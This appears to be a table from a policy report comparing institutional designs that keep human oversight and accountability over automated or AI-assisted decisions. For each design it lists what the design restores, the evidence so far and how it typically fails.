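| Design | What it restores | Evidence so far | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged authority | Verification and individual judgment, mainly in the early stages | Utah's pilots, with no serious incident in Doctronic's first three months and no robust evidence of benefit | Small samples miss rare, grave errors |
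| Named senior manager | Testimony and consequences | The TSB case, which involved ordinary IT | The manager lacks control and absorbs blame |
| Involvement graded by impact | Individual judgment in serious cases | Canada's experience since 2020, with little proof of better decisions | The department grades itself too low |
| Mandated oversight | The power to override or stop the system | None yet for the AI Act; Green's survey gives reason for doubt | The overseer has authority but catches few errors |
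| Volume limits | Time to verify and judge | A long-standing rule for laboratory slides | Queues grow, or new tools become a reason to raise the limit |
| Batch ownership | Consequences, and refusal of a whole batch | Established practice in medicines; little for decisions about people | Unusual cases disappear in the sample |
| Strict liability with insurance | Consequences for the institution | British law on self-driving vehicles | People who never discover the error get nothing |
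| Protection for objectors | Refusal and testimony | Staley's fine; experiments with hypothetical malpractice cases | The people who would object have left |
| Reversal plan | The ability to return every contribution to people | Change Healthcare, as a warning | Staff lose their skills, or managers ignore the triggers |
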